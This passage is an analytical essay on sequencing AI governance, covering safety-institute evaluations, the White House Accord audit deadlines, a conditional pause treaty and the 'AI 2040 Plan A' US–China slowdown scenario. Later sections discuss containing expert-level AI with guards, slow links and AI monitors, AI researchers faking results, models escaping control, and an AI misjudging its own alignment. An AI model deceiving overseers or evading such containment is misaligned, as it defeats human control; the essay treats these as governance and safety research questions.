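Some monitoring can also start early. Belfield thinks the easiest check is whether companies have published the documents they promised. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish policies on the risks they would not accept and the precautions they would take, and checking whether they did requires no treaty or new technology.

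Data-centre audits come last on the path to the agency, but they come earlier elsewhere in the paper. National auditors receive usage reports from the largest data centres in the third of four phases of domestic regulation, and may later inspect the centres. Under the chips agreement, inspectors make random physical checks on suppliers and data centres in the second of four phases, before chips have any special security features.

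One of Belfield's two reasons for making the international audits wait is that governments and companies dislike foreign inspectors. In the 1990s, the American drug industry lobbied against checks under the Biological Weapons Convention to protect its trade secrets. This is a sensible reason to expect delay, though negotiators could use the time to work out what an inspector may see.

The other, technical reason is that the agency's inspectors would mainly check that nobody had tampered with the monitoring features on the chips, and they can't do that before the features exist. This order is necessary for that kind of audit, but inspectors could compare the chips in a building with a register much sooner. Belfield thinks such a register could begin with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

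### What has happened since 2024

The evaluations have taken place. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, based on tests of more than 30 frontier systems, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). The institutes have also jointly tested AI agents.

Evaluations can contribute less to the later steps than Belfield's path suggests. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) points out that nobody yet knows how to make them valid, reliable and comprehensive. A small change in the wording of a prompt can alter a model's score considerably. AISI itself said in 2024 that evaluations could not certify a system as safe. Evaluations can still warn governments about a danger, as Belfield hoped, but they are a weak basis for a safeguard that determines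 which models are safe enough.

The network still exists, but with a narrower purpose. Ten members, not including China, launched it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

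The new focus did produce something Belfield wanted. At a meeting in Seoul in 2026, the network presented its first guidance on best practice, which AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes. The guidance is written for outside evaluators and covers how to choose a benchmark, make results comparable, bring out a model's full abilities and keep proper logs. The members intend to work on AI agents next. Belfield argued that an agreed way of testing becomes a standard once countries build it into their own regulation. The network has now done the first part, agreeing on a way of testing, but its guidance does not define what result would be unacceptable.

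Governments were supposed to answer that question at the summits. In Seoul they said they would work towards proposals on severe risk thresholds in time for the next summit, in Paris. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration in February 2025. The series continued in India as the "AI Impact Summit", and other bodies have taken up some of its work. A UN scientific panel released a preliminary report in July 2026, and the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva. In the same month, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, the first new intergovernmental body for AI. Belfield had thought an agency of US allies without China was more likely.

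Monitoring has begun more within individual jurisdictions than internationally. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, is in force, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, so regulators in both places have legal requirements to compare companies' conduct against. In November 2026, the World Internet Conference was still recommending that countries coordinate their checks, starting with a review of companies' promises. There is no International AI Agency to send inspectors into data centres. The audits that American companies are now arranging cover their models and internal controls, and do not involve counting chips or checking them for tampering.

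Belfield expected institutions, once created, to generate pressure to close loopholes and harmonise standards. The evidence so far is mixed. The network has kept working and has produced common methods, but the American reporting duties underlying his domestic regime came from an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. A gradual plan that takes decades has to survive many changes of government. It is also much slower than the other plans, whose authors worry about what AI companies may build within a few years.

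### Where capacity is weakest

The World Internet Conference's report assesses how ready 24 countries are to govern frontier AI, based on public information up to 31 August 2026. Researchers from Beijing and Cambridge lead the programme that produced it. They graded each country on 22 indicators, and the top two grades mean that a country has "relatively stable arrangements". Several indicators correspond roughly to Belfield's steps.

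| Belfield's step | Closest indicator | Countries with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Attacking systems to find weaknesses, evaluating whole systems and auditing their safety | Fewer than 40% |
| Network of institutes | Taking part in international bodies and sharing test methods | More than half |
| Safeguards | Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Monitoring | Independent verification and continuing review of compliance | More than 40% |
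| Monitoring | Reporting incidents and near misses | About a quarter |
| Data-centre audits | Registering AI assets, auditing activity and detecting anomalies | Relatively low |

More countries can write standards than can test a model against them. If countries had built up their abilities in Belfield's order, evaluation would be the strongest. Among the capacities for which the share of countries is published, control over deployment is the weakest. Only about a fifth of the countries have stable arrangements for restricting what a system may do once it is in use, and fewer than 30% have them for warning other countries about risks and rehearsing a joint response.

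These shares count every country equally, which makes them a harsh test of Belfield's plan. The plan requires good inspectors mainly in the few countries where companies train frontier models, and the high-income countries in the sample were better prepared overall. Public documents may also omit what governments do in secret. Still, the pattern suggests that investing in testers and incident reporting would now help more than another round of standards.

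### Hiring auditors before writing the standards

Belfield's path puts agreed safeguards before monitoring, and monitoring before audits. The Trump administration's arrangement with AI companies appears to reverse this. On 29 September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards. It had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they then agreed:

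| What each company is to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a dated plan for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to convene independent board members to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

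The deadline for hiring auditors therefore falls a month before the deadline for the standards. But, as Stan notes, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The head start does no harm if they spend January learning how a company works and examine its controls in February.

The last date is more awkward because a board committee that meets by 31 January may have to review compliance with standards that are only just in place, before any auditor has reported. The companies have promised only to "aim" for this meeting, so they could hold a short one in January and another when the auditor has findings, though the Accord's timetable doesn't require a second meeting.

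Who writes the standards matters more than when they appear. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House's wording as "minimum internal standards for internal controls". Six companies could adopt six different minimums. An auditor could then check whether a company follows its own rules, but a company with lax rules would pass most easily.

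People who sell audits have complained that their trade lacks rules. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) argues that a credible market would keep careless firms from undercutting those that do the work properly. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who will audit the auditors. Her company sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain if they were required, but her worry is reasonable because under the Accord a company chooses its own auditor.

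### A framework whose measurements don't exist yet

The most detailed case for building the standards first concerns another American proposal. On 2 June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law on frontier AI. The law would require yearly independent audits, have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, test the most capable models before release, and override state laws on the same risks. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) reviewed the blueprint line by line for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. She concluded that it reads like a list of duties but "is really a sequence with unstated prerequisites".

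Three of those prerequisites are missing. There is no agreed method for measuring how far AI has begun to improve itself, or how likely people are to lose control of it. The blueprint never defines "severe risk", although the rules on testing, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term. There is also no established pool of auditors qualified to examine frontier AI, so CAISI would first have to help create one and certify its members. Khan expects this work to take years.

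She worries most that Congress will do the quick parts first. It could cancel state laws with a single vote while CAISI was still developing its tests. That would remove SB 53 and its penalties before working federal rules could replace them. This premature step would be hard to undo because, as Khan says, lawmakers rarely find it easy to revisit such structural choices.

OpenAI's text sets out the order of steps more carefully than Khan's summary implies. It would make CAISI's tests compulsory only once the agency has enough expertise and capacity, and would override state law "with this comprehensive federal framework in place". But "in place" could mean either that Congress has passed the framework or that CAISI can operate it, and Khan fears the gap between the two. Congress could close that gap by keeping state laws in force until CAISI had completed a specified number of evaluations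 with published methods.

The compulsory test is weak even after CAISI is ready. CAISI could recommend changes but couldn't block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. The rule would therefore constrain companies least when CAISI was busiest. Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead.

She also questions whether private auditors are a prerequisite. The US government uses private assessors for cloud computing services because it has too many to assess by itself. There are only about five frontier developers, so government staff could audit them, perhaps sooner and more independently than a firm paid by the company it audits. This would remove the need to build and certify a new profession. But the measurements would still be missing, and the government would still have to compete with AI companies for the few people who know how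 to make them.

### What auditing first gains and loses

An auditor can do useful work before there is a common standard. She can check whether a company has carried out the precautions it announced, whether its records are good enough to reconstruct an incident, and whether staff can switch off the monitoring. Her findings can also improve the standards, because people who have never seen a company's systems may write rules that nobody can check. Good definitions can take a long time. A 2022 US law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents, and Khan notes that four years later officials had still not settled which incidents count.

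The drawback is that nobody can compare the results. If one auditor finds a few failures at one company and another finds many at its rival, the difference may come from the models or from the tests. The World Internet Conference warns that the same model can get different verdicts under different benchmarks and definitions of risk. A favourable report may therefore reassure the public more than it should. Companies may also become attached to the first methods they pay for and resist stricter ones later.

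So standards have to come before a pass-or-fail audit, just as a benchmark has to be written before a watermarking rule can cite it. An audit that only lists findings can go ahead without them. The network's guidance for outside evaluators makes such an audit more useful than it would have been in 2024, since auditors can follow the same procedures while governments argue about thresholds. But findings only help if someone acts on them, and France's evaluation institute, another member of the network, advises testers with limited resources to decide first which decision their work will inform, and for whom. Under the Accord, the audits would most naturally inform the board committee. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was also considering whether to turn the Accord into binding regulation. If it does, lawmakers could learn from the first audits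 which commitments are worth enforcing.

### A treaty that gives the institutes power to pause

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional AI safety treaty that would give the same institutes much more authority. Governments would agree on a compute threshold above which auditors would examine each developer's models, information security and internal governance. An international network of safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. The treaty is "conditional" because development may continue as long as the risks stay acceptable.

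Audits are thus part of this treaty's core, whereas Belfield leaves international inspections until last and relies on withholding chips to enforce the rules. His institutes can start while tests are still immature, because at first they only share information. An institute that can halt a project worth billions first needs test results that will hold up when a hostile company or government disputes them.

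The available tests make this difficult. Scholefield and colleagues report Luca Righetti's argument that a model which fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one which passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer biology questions very well and still be of little use to an amateur trying to build a weapon. Righetti would first identify the evidence that would persuade policymakers to act, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts succeed with the model's help, and then design tests to provide it. Earlier proposals by Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead make the developer prove that its system is safe.

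Governments could sign the treaty before the tests improve, but its effect would then depend on who has the burden of proof. If the institutes must prove that a model is dangerous, weak tests will let most models through, and the power to pause will seldom be used. If the burden is on developers to prove safety, most models above the threshold will be stopped because the tests are too weak to clear them, and the treaty will work much like a halt.

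The threshold can be ready sooner, because laws already contain examples. The EU uses 10^25 FLOP to identify models that may pose systemic risks, and Biden's executive order used 10^26 for its reporting rules. Proposals for international agreements range from 10^21 to 10^25, with revisions expected as algorithms improve. The institutes are further from being ready. Since Scholefield and colleagues wrote, the institutes' network has moved towards the science of measurement, and its members have published advice for evaluators. Governments would have to give the network legal powers it has never had before it could order a pause.

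## Plan A: a US–China deal and a slower climb to superintelligence

In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, the American and Chinese governments control the pace of AI development. Scholefield and colleagues would instead let a network of institutes pause it when the risks became unacceptable. Under Plan A, the two governments stop frontier training for a time, let it resume under joint supervision, and stop it again once AI matches the best human experts. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, ten years later than the project expects if governments don't intervene. Plan A relies on tracking chips, as Scher and colleagues' proposal does, but uses the tracking to keep AI progress slow rather than to enforce a long halt.

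The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. Plan A presents its recommendation as a year-by-year story, with more than a dozen supplements on the details. Ryan Greenblatt, who criticised Bowman's checklist, is one of the six authors listed in *AI 2040 Plan A Thread*. He had proposed that developers pause for at least three years once AI is about as capable as the best human experts. Plan A describes how two rival governments might arrange such a pause.

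### From a first pause to superintelligence

In the scenario, AI dominates the American presidential election of 2028, and the new administration offers China a deal. The main steps follow in this order:

| Date in the scenario | Step |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China agree on a deal, declare their data centres and stop training new models |
| By 2030 | Inspectors monitor the chip supply and nearly all existing chips |
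| Early 2030s | Companies resume training with their research open to view, under a capability ceiling that both countries raise together |
| About 2035 | Progress pauses when AI reaches the level of top human experts |
| 2035 to 2039 | Those systems do alignment research inside guarded data centres |
| 2040 | Governments hand some of their authority to aligned AI, and superintelligence follows |

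Kokotajlo gave the four principles behind these steps in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). He said governments should gain time by preventing an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and progress accelerates sharply. They should also make AI research transparent, spread AI widely and keep progress reversible. Wide access follows from the first two principles, because slower companies catch up when the leaders publish their methods and nobody races ahead. Reversibility addresses a danger that the rest of the plan creates, because the world keeps building chips during the slowdown and a race that restarted later would go faster.

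The first pause uses a deliberately crude rule. Inspectors check only that chips are running existing models (inference) and not training new ones. According to *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, this rule stays in place during a long period of negotiation. The two governments can therefore stop training before they agree on detailed rules for resuming it.

Resuming requires companies to publish their algorithms and let outsiders work with their models, though the weights stay secret. Each government can then see what the other country's companies are doing, and if it objects, the two can discuss a ban.

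During the climb, the project wants AI to improve mainly through more compute and only a little through better algorithms, because a secret programme anywhere in the world could use a published algorithm but couldn't use a monitored data centre. To keep the extra compute from being used in a later race, each country builds its new data centres where the other can easily destroy them, with America's in Mongolia and China's in Canada. The chips also stop working unless the rival country keeps sending them encrypted permission. The project calls this arrangement mutually assured compute destruction.

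The deal eventually covers robots too. Countries agree to let their production of robots and compute grow no more than fourfold a year, partly so that a country that broke the deal could not quickly rebuild its chip factories. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a sympathetic review, predicts that the robot cap will be the hardest part to negotiate. A per-person limit would reduce China's lead, and the United States would object to a limit based on how many robots each country already has. The reviewer would add robots a year or two after the first agreement, because rapid rebuilding is only a small danger at the start. The chip rules don't depend on the robot cap, so delaying the cap seems a sensible way to shorten the first negotiation.

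### The numbers behind the order

Neither government will slow its own companies unless it can tell whether the other has done the same, so the plan's first step is to find the chips. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, explains how in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). As under MIRI's agreement, inspectors would look for large data centres and follow sales records to find existing chips. They would also watch the few companies and factories that supply new chips, which could go only to licensed customers. The project estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips.

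The two countries would then move the chips to licensed sites and install equipment that shows each country what the other's chips are doing. The project thinks engineers would need one to two years to finish this equipment. The first devices would cost several billion dollars, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of a new data centre. The cost is small enough that governments could fund the development now, before any deal.

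The missing 1.5% of chips matters because a government might use them for a secret project. The team estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could obtain 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) without giving the United States clear evidence. A reader quotes this estimate in the discussion of *Additional Research for Plan A*. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so 1.5% would be three million. In a branch where China cheats, the secret project has about 500,000.

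One reader couldn't understand why the secret project would need until about 2044 to build a superintelligence, when the leading companies had been about a year away from one before the deal. The AI Futures Project replied, in the discussion under its announcement, that progress depends heavily on compute and the secret project has far less of it.

A rough calculation shows how one year becomes more than ten. The team estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, according to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. If the same relation holds in reverse, then

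time for the secret project = time left for a leading company × 5^(log₁₀ of its compute disadvantage)

The team expects a secret project to have about 30 times less compute than the leading companies had before the deal. With one year left, that gives about 11 years (5^1.48). The table shows the results under other assumptions.

| Time left for a leading company when the deal starts | 10 times less compute | 30 times less | 100 times less |
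|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5 years | 11 years | 25 years |
| 3 months | 15 months | 2.7 years | 6 years |

This is much simpler than the team's own model. It leaves out both published research, which would help a secret project, and inspectors, who might catch it. But it shows how much depends on starting early. If the deal begins when the leading companies are only three months from superintelligence, a secret project could get there in under three years, long before anyone has used the pause to solve alignment.

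In the scenario, the deal starts a year before AI can automate coding, and one of the authors says secret projects would be much more worrying if it started later. This timing may be the plan's most demanding prerequisite. When Kokotajlo spoke to Rodriguez in July 2026, his median forecast was that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. If he is right, a deal in 2029 will be too late to meet that condition. The Plan A team would like a deal sooner and favours taking the plan to the Trump administration, but it also thinks governments will be readier to act once AI has had larger effects.

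### How long the pause can last

The secret project is one of four reasons Alexander gives for not pausing indefinitely. The second is that treaties break down over time. The START agreements on nuclear weapons lasted for decades before they collapsed, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The third is that training gets cheaper as chips and algorithms improve. A system that needs a data centre the size of a city today may eventually need only the hardware of a university department, and then inspectors could not find everyone able to build it. The fourth is that delay leaves the world exposed for longer to other dangers that AI might help to prevent, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, though he thinks this reason alone would allow a slightly longer wait. Alexander concludes that governments should get what they want from the deal within a decade or two.

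The treaty's fragility seems to be the tightest of these limits. In the LessWrong comments on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a team member estimated around a 10% chance that a secret project would reach the level of top experts undetected before 2040, and more like a 50% chance that the deal would dissolve or seriously degrade by then.

If the risk of breakdown is the same every year, a 50% risk over ten years is about 7% a year. A deal that begins in 2030 then has a 71% chance of surviving until 2035, when the expert-level pause starts, a 50% chance of surviving until 2040, 35% until 2045 and 25% until 2050. The benefit of five more years of alignment research after 2040 would therefore have to outweigh a further 15 percentage points of breakdown risk.

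Kokotajlo would nevertheless extend the pause for as long as necessary if nobody had solved alignment by 2040, so 2040 is a forecast of when the work will be finished rather than a deadline. The two positions are compatible only if the deal becomes easier to keep over time. The team expects it to, because in the scenario reliable lie detectors for humans arrive around 2037, and governments can use them to question each other's officials about secret projects. *Plan A by AI 2040* puts the chance that lie detection works in time at about 70%. If it doesn't, the governments may have to choose between ending the pause too early and watching it collapse.

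A complete shutdown, which the project calls Plan S, faces the same limits. The team is sympathetic to it but fears that it would collapse within a decade or so, leaving the world to race again with little gained. The team prefers to use the time to build more capable AI that can help with alignment. It would change its preference if the deal looked durable, or if more capable systems turned out to be little help.

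### A wise America and a realistic China

The plan's largest assumption is that the United States will be wise and foresighted. Alexander says that the scenario makes it so by "narrative fiat", while other countries behave believably and cheat when it benefits them. The scenario does suggest that AI forecasters could improve decisions by advising voters and politicians. But most of these forecasters arrive in the 2030s, after the deal, so they can't explain why an American president proposes it.

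The team gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, and doesn't present this assumption as a forecast. Kokotajlo thinks that even if the plan did happen, the chance of total catastrophe would be roughly 15%. The team also expects the leading AI companies to oppose the deal strongly, since they would lose their secrets and their lead, but the scenario includes little about how a president would overcome their opposition. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog asked why a government this alarmed wouldn't simply take over the companies, an outcome the scenario doesn't cover.

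By contrast, the team tries to show why China would consent. In the scenario, China is well behind in AI in 2029 and has much less compute. A government that expects to lose a race should prefer an enforced tie, especially if it also worries about social disruption and loss of control.

Critics doubt that China will see its position this way. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead at perhaps eight months and points out that China leads in batteries, electricity, robots and much else. China's leaders may see no need for one of the most intrusive agreements in history. Kokotajlo conceded that if China caught up, or didn't realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal, the argument that it would agree to a deal would be much weaker. He added that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal, because the side that is falling behind has more to gain from one.

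Another reader complained that the scenario treats China as a single actor. The reader argued that a deal that makes ordinary Chinese citizens rich might still weaken Xi Jinping and his circle, who would decide whether to sign. Someone else replied that those leaders could lose their power or even their lives if China lost the race.

The two countries' interests may also be hard to reconcile. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that China would want access to American algorithms and time to catch up, but Washington would refuse to give either. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Zvi Mowshowitz agrees in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that the two sides will struggle to agree on terms, but notes that many agreements looked impossible until a crisis changed what governments wanted.

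So the deal has to come when China is far enough behind to want it and America is frightened enough to give up its lead. Nobody can schedule that, and a fixed date such as 2029 is little help. The terms and the inspection equipment should therefore be ready beforehand.

Kokotajlo has since revised the first step, and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies and then invite China to match the rules. Chinese developers rely heavily on American advances, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. His new order resembles ControlAI's policy of starting with national laws, and it weakens the claim that America can't slow down until China has agreed. For now, he suggests measures such as tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers and limiting the share of compute that companies use for research, for example to 20%, with the rest going to customers. Congress could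 adopt all of these without a treaty.

### Transparency as a step of its own

Research transparency could also begin before a deal. Ajeya Cotra, who works for the AI evaluator METR, writes in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that she considers transparency the central part of Plan A, because nobody knows enough about AI yet to write good safety rules and secrecy makes it harder to learn.

Her example is METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, for which several AI companies answered questions about their systems. METR had to decide in advance what might be dangerous and show that each question was clearly connected to that danger. It could ask whether a model reasoned in a form people can't read, but it couldn't ask a company to describe its whole training process and then follow up on anything surprising. Company lawyers reviewed the answers. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss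 all the material, and when outside experts joined, they raised many points the group had missed.

Under total research transparency, outside scientists could look for dangers that nobody had thought to ask about. Rules would be easier to write, since regulators would not need to foresee every loophole. They would also be easier to enforce, because researchers at rival companies would notice violations and have an incentive to report them. The public could check that a company had not trained its AI to be secretly loyal to someone, which is important if governments and armies will depend on such systems.

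Cotra acknowledges that under full transparency, companies would lose enormously valuable trade secrets and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. These losses are a good reason to make full transparency part of a deal with China, so that the United States gets something in return, but a weaker reason to delay partial transparency. Cotra expects that the world will probably have to settle for outside audits, ideally by evaluators who work inside the companies. Anthropic's recent commitment to embedded evaluators shows that a company can start on this without a treaty.

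Greenblatt says that verification and very strong transparency would help quite a lot even if governments carried out the rest of Plan A badly. If so, these two steps are worth taking even if we doubt the later ones will work.

### Compute that accumulates during the deal

Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, objects that the slowdown could make a later race much more dangerous. He compares the data centres built during the deal to dry tinder stacked inside a city while the residents hold back a fire. From the project's own figures, he calculates that the world would have about 100 times as much compute in 2033 as in 2030, and about 100 times as much again by 2040. If every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion five times as fast, the effect is very large:

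| Year in which the deal breaks down | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed of the explosion | Time for a process that would have taken a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | about 2 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | about 600 times | less than a day |

Algorithms accumulate too, because companies must publish new methods, including any that governments then forbid them to use. A country that left the deal could adopt all the forbidden methods at once. More companies and countries would also have enough compute to start an intelligence explosion, and each might be tempted to go first for fear that another was about to.

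How much this matters depends on what would have happened without the deal. If an uncontrolled intelligence explosion was almost certain to kill everyone anyway, making it faster changes little. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented one, Plan A could create a danger that wouldn't otherwise exist.

The project's answer to cheating is mutually assured compute destruction, which is supposed to return both countries to roughly where they were before the deal. Davidson doubts that it would work, because a violation might take days to detect and the intelligence explosion could be over by then. The cheating country might also defend its data centres, or copy its models elsewhere before the data centres are destroyed.

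His main worry is that nobody would carry out the threat. In nuclear deterrence, each country refrains from attacking because the other would retaliate. The same reasoning would stop China from destroying American data centres after an American violation, because China would then lose its own. China would also come out of the exchange weaker. In the scenario, China has somewhat more than half as much compute as the United States in 2040, but only a tenth as many chips in safe storage, where neither side can destroy them. Each country would also have to destroy the other's chip factories and robots, which by then make up most of the physical economy.

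Davidson suggests initially reversing the plan's approach. Governments would ban new data centres and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better software. If that proved too dangerous, they could build more compute later. Starting with compute is harder to undo, because people would resist demolishing data centres worth trillions. Putting the reversible step first is a strong argument for this order. But better software, unlike hardware, can leak to secret projects. Software progress may also produce AI whose reasoning people can't read, while larger models can be more legible.

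Thomas Larsen, one of the scenario's authors, accepts that building more data centres is justified only under certain conditions. *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A* lists them: faster progress must bring large benefits, for instance because secret projects are a serious threat, and both verification and the destruction of compute must be reliable. These conditions must be met before the climb of the early 2030s, but testing the destruction of compute would wreck a large part of the world economy.

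*Plan A by AI 2040* makes the best counterargument, which is that speed is probably not the main source of danger. What people know about alignment when the explosion begins may matter more, and they should know far more in 2040 than in 2030. The AIs and humans may also choose to go slower than they could. A late breakdown is therefore less alarming than it looks from Davidson's figures, provided that alignment research has gone well. A breakdown in 2033 would be worse in this respect, because the explosion would already be 25 times as fast and researchers would have had only three years to work on alignment.

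Some readers would go further than Davidson and dismantle the chip industry. One, who trusted governments to control physical objects but not to judge every new algorithm, proposed destroying many existing chips, the factories and the machines that equip them. This reader estimated that a country that broke the agreement would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild and train frontier models again. The AI Futures Project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better. Its main worry was that 100,000 hidden chips, which would give a country little advantage if the world had plenty of monitored compute, might be decisive if there were almost none.

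### Settling disputes under the deal

Even a deal that both countries want to keep will produce disagreements. In the scenario's 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while people use it. American regulators want a ban, because they can't test in advance for abilities a model may acquire later, but Chinese regulators think the work is fine. The US president and Xi bargain, threaten and shout until Xi agrees to a mutual ban.

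*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the agreement is incomplete, because Plan A explains in detail how each country could destroy the other's data centres but not how they would try to settle a dispute first. The essay's author doubts that any government would put its economy at a rival's mercy on such terms. Radar can detect a nuclear missile launch, but a warning about dangerous AI would come from experts who often disagree. A country that depended less on AI than its rival might even trigger the destruction on purpose to gain an advantage.

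Kokotajlo replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal. He thinks transparency and case-by-case bargaining would still be a great improvement on an unsupervised race. That may be true once the deal exists, but the objection is about whether governments would sign it. The plan leaves room to address this, since negotiators could use the first pause to agree on a procedure for disputes before either country moves its data centres within the other's reach.

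The same essay warns that inspection equipment could let governments read nearly everything people do with AI. The plan allows some computing with a guarantee that nobody keeps the data, but caps it at 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. Kokotajlo answered that surveillance would probably be worse under every alternative except a shutdown, and that Plan A would still work with a much larger private share. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander rejects the comparison with a police state. The rules he defends there let governments know where the chips are, which is much less intrusive than reading what passes through them. A government could keep the monitoring and drop the privacy rules, so legislatures would do well to pass the privacy rules first.

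### Keeping research insights from spreading

Plan A controls compute much more tightly than ideas. One reader of the announcement feared that researchers would discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Controlling data centres would then achieve little. The reader wanted to limit advanced research to people with security clearances and punish anyone who spread the results.

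Kokotajlo thought that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and safety claims, though he was open to stricter rules if governments wanted them and could limit the harm. Another commenter asked how secrecy would keep the deal stable, since if Chinese and American officials sat in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of the efficient algorithm and either could run it in secret. The first reader had no real answer and hoped mainly that secrecy would delay the discovery.

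The team also expects transparency to slow research, because a company gains less from a discovery that it has to share. But scientists like to publish, and being first is still worth something. Romeo Dean, a co-author, accepted on a podcast that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress has to come from regulation. This makes the order within the deal more important, because if companies began publishing everything before regulators could stop dangerous lines of research, those methods would spread faster than they do now under secrecy. Effective regulators therefore have to be in place before training resumes.

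Some readers doubt that regulators could manage it. One imagined an understaffed American agency trying to find out why an Indian model had quietly become smarter, while also handling complaints about bias and the environment. This reader thought such a system could at most halve the speed of algorithmic progress. Old open-weight models are another gap, since anyone with a copy could improve them with newly published methods, and inspectors could not recall them.

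### Holding AI at the level of experts

The plan's longest stage depends on keeping AI at about the level of top human experts for roughly five years. The team chose this level because such systems could do a lot of alignment research but should be possible to contain even if they are misaligned. Guards search everyone who enters or leaves the data centres, and the network connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour and report it to people.

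Containment also solves the problem Bowman faced, that researchers need AI's help with alignment before they can fully trust it. In Plan A, human researchers first use contained systems to produce AI researchers that don't fake their results, and only then give them the larger alignment problem. Alexander imagines these AI researchers contributing tens of billions of researcher-years.

A commenter on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* found this impossible to believe. The commenter expected superintelligence within a few years, whatever the rules were, because millions of expert-level systems would be at work. A member of the team asked who would build it, since inspectors would watch all legal research and a secret project would have little compute. The commenter replied that people would lose control of "a million digital von Neumanns" regardless of regulation.

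This disagreement is about whether containment works, and the scenario can't settle it. The team's fallback is to pause at whatever lower level of capability people can still control. That is a better rule than the one in the timeline, because it ties the pause to a safety condition instead of a comparison with humans. But weaker systems would do less useful research, so the pause would have to last longer, and the chance of a breakdown would grow every year.

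Nate Soares of MIRI doubts the research for a different reason. He thinks people working with AI on alignment would probably converge on wrong answers, and would press on when they should back off. Yet he calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a good future he has seen. He thinks attempting it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to a shutdown, and that this could work. He sees the climb as useful mainly if governments remain able to abandon it.

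### When to trust AI with power

Once people are very certain that the systems are aligned, governments give them control of what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer. Political leaders still make everyday policy, but an aligned AI controls things like nuclear weapons and refuses to take part in a coup. This handover comes before superintelligence because the main threats to a longer wait come from humans, such as war or a government leaving the deal. With those threats under control, the AIs could take as long as they needed. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards in the scenario, but Alexander says this is only for the sake of the story and that the wait could last until 2100.

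Putting the handoff first is reasonable if the systems are aligned, but the plan needs a much clearer test of whether they are. In the scenario, alignment becomes a science in 2038 and engineers have a standard procedure for making an AI honest. *Plan A by AI 2040* points out that an AI could be mistaken about its own alignment. It would then pass a lie detector while sincerely saying something false.

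The systems may also need good judgement about questions of value, since in the scenario they help decide humanity's long-term future. A commenter noted that the plan never explains how they acquire it. The team agreed that this might be very difficult and said it wished it had thought about it more carefully. It hopes people will make progress during the years with human-level AI.

Richard Ngo, who worked on the scenario as a paid critic, would like a slower handoff, and according to Mowshowitz so would its authors. They chose a quick one because they don't expect the deal to last. If lie detectors and better inspections made the deal durable, governments could delay the handoff until independent researchers in several countries had tried and failed to show that the systems were unsafe.

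## A four-phase roadmap for a company with a short lead

Under Plan A, researchers get about five years to work on alignment with expert-level AI, because two governments have agreed to stop at that level. Without such a deal, a careful company can stop only until its competitors catch up. Greenblatt and Larsen, who both worked on Plan A, drafted an alignment roadmap for this situation. *AI 2040* lists the roadmap among its supplements under "Speculative Analysis".

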